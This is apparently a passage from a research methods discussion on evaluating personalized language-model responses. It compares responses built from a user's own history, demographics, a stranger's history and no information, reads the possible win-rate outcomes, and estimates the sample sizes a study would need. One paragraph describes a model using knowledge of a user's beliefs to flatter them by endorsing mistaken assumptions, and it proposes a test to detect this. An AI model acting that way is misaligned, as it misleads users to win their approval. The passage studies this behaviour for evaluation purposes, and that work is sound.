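All four versions should have the same length limit, and none should mention facts about the user, because a reference to an old knee injury, for example, would reveal whose history the model had used. Excluding these facts also removes some useful personalization, so a second round could allow them and measure how much they matter.

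Researchers can use the notes from step 3 to check whether the preferred response contains what the participant asked for. The repeated rankings measure how consistent each person is. *PREFINE* (2025) points out that the usual measures of agreement between annotators don't apply when each person judges different outputs.

For a model that learns individuals, the earlier formulas for squared error predict that responses based on the person's own history will do best on average, followed by those based on demographics and then those based on a stranger's history, which misleads the model. This order won't hold for every person. The first runner's preferred amount of explanation is 2, so she would probably like the response built from no information (aimed at 4) better than the demographic one (aimed at 4.5).

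| Average result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Own history beats demographics, which beat the stranger's history | The model uses evidence about the individual |
| Own history, stranger's history and demographics tie, and all beat no information | The model makes a demographic guess that users find helpful |
| Own and stranger's histories tie, and both beat demographics | Any similar history helps, through shared topics, a more agreeable tone or group details missing from the profile |
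| Own history and demographics tie, and both beat the stranger's history | A wrong history does harm, but the right one adds nothing users value |
| All four tie | The model ignores the information, or users don't care about the changes |
| No information beats the other three | Personalization makes the responses worse |

As in the automatic tests, comparing responses based on the participant's own history with responses based on demographics measures the gain from that history, while comparing them with responses based on a stranger's history exaggerates that gain. But the comparison with the stranger's history cancels out some of the extra agreement that any personal context produces, because both sets of responses draw on someone's conversations.

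Comparing the two versions may not cancel all the effect of flattery, since a model can flatter people more precisely when it knows their opinions. Some requests should therefore contain a mistaken assumption, and independent experts should count how often each version accepts it. If people prefer the own-history responses mainly on those requests, and because the responses endorse the mistake, the model has learned what the person believes but is using it to please them.

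A study should report a tie only if the confidence interval for the win rate excludes any gain that would matter, for example by lying entirely between 45% and 55%. Finding no significant difference is not enough. In the study with 28 volunteers, the reported interval of 57.4% to 76.6% suggests that win rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. With that much variation and 15 requests per person, detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about 200 people, and detecting 60% would take about 50. A study of 28 people could reliably detect only a win rate of about 63% or more.
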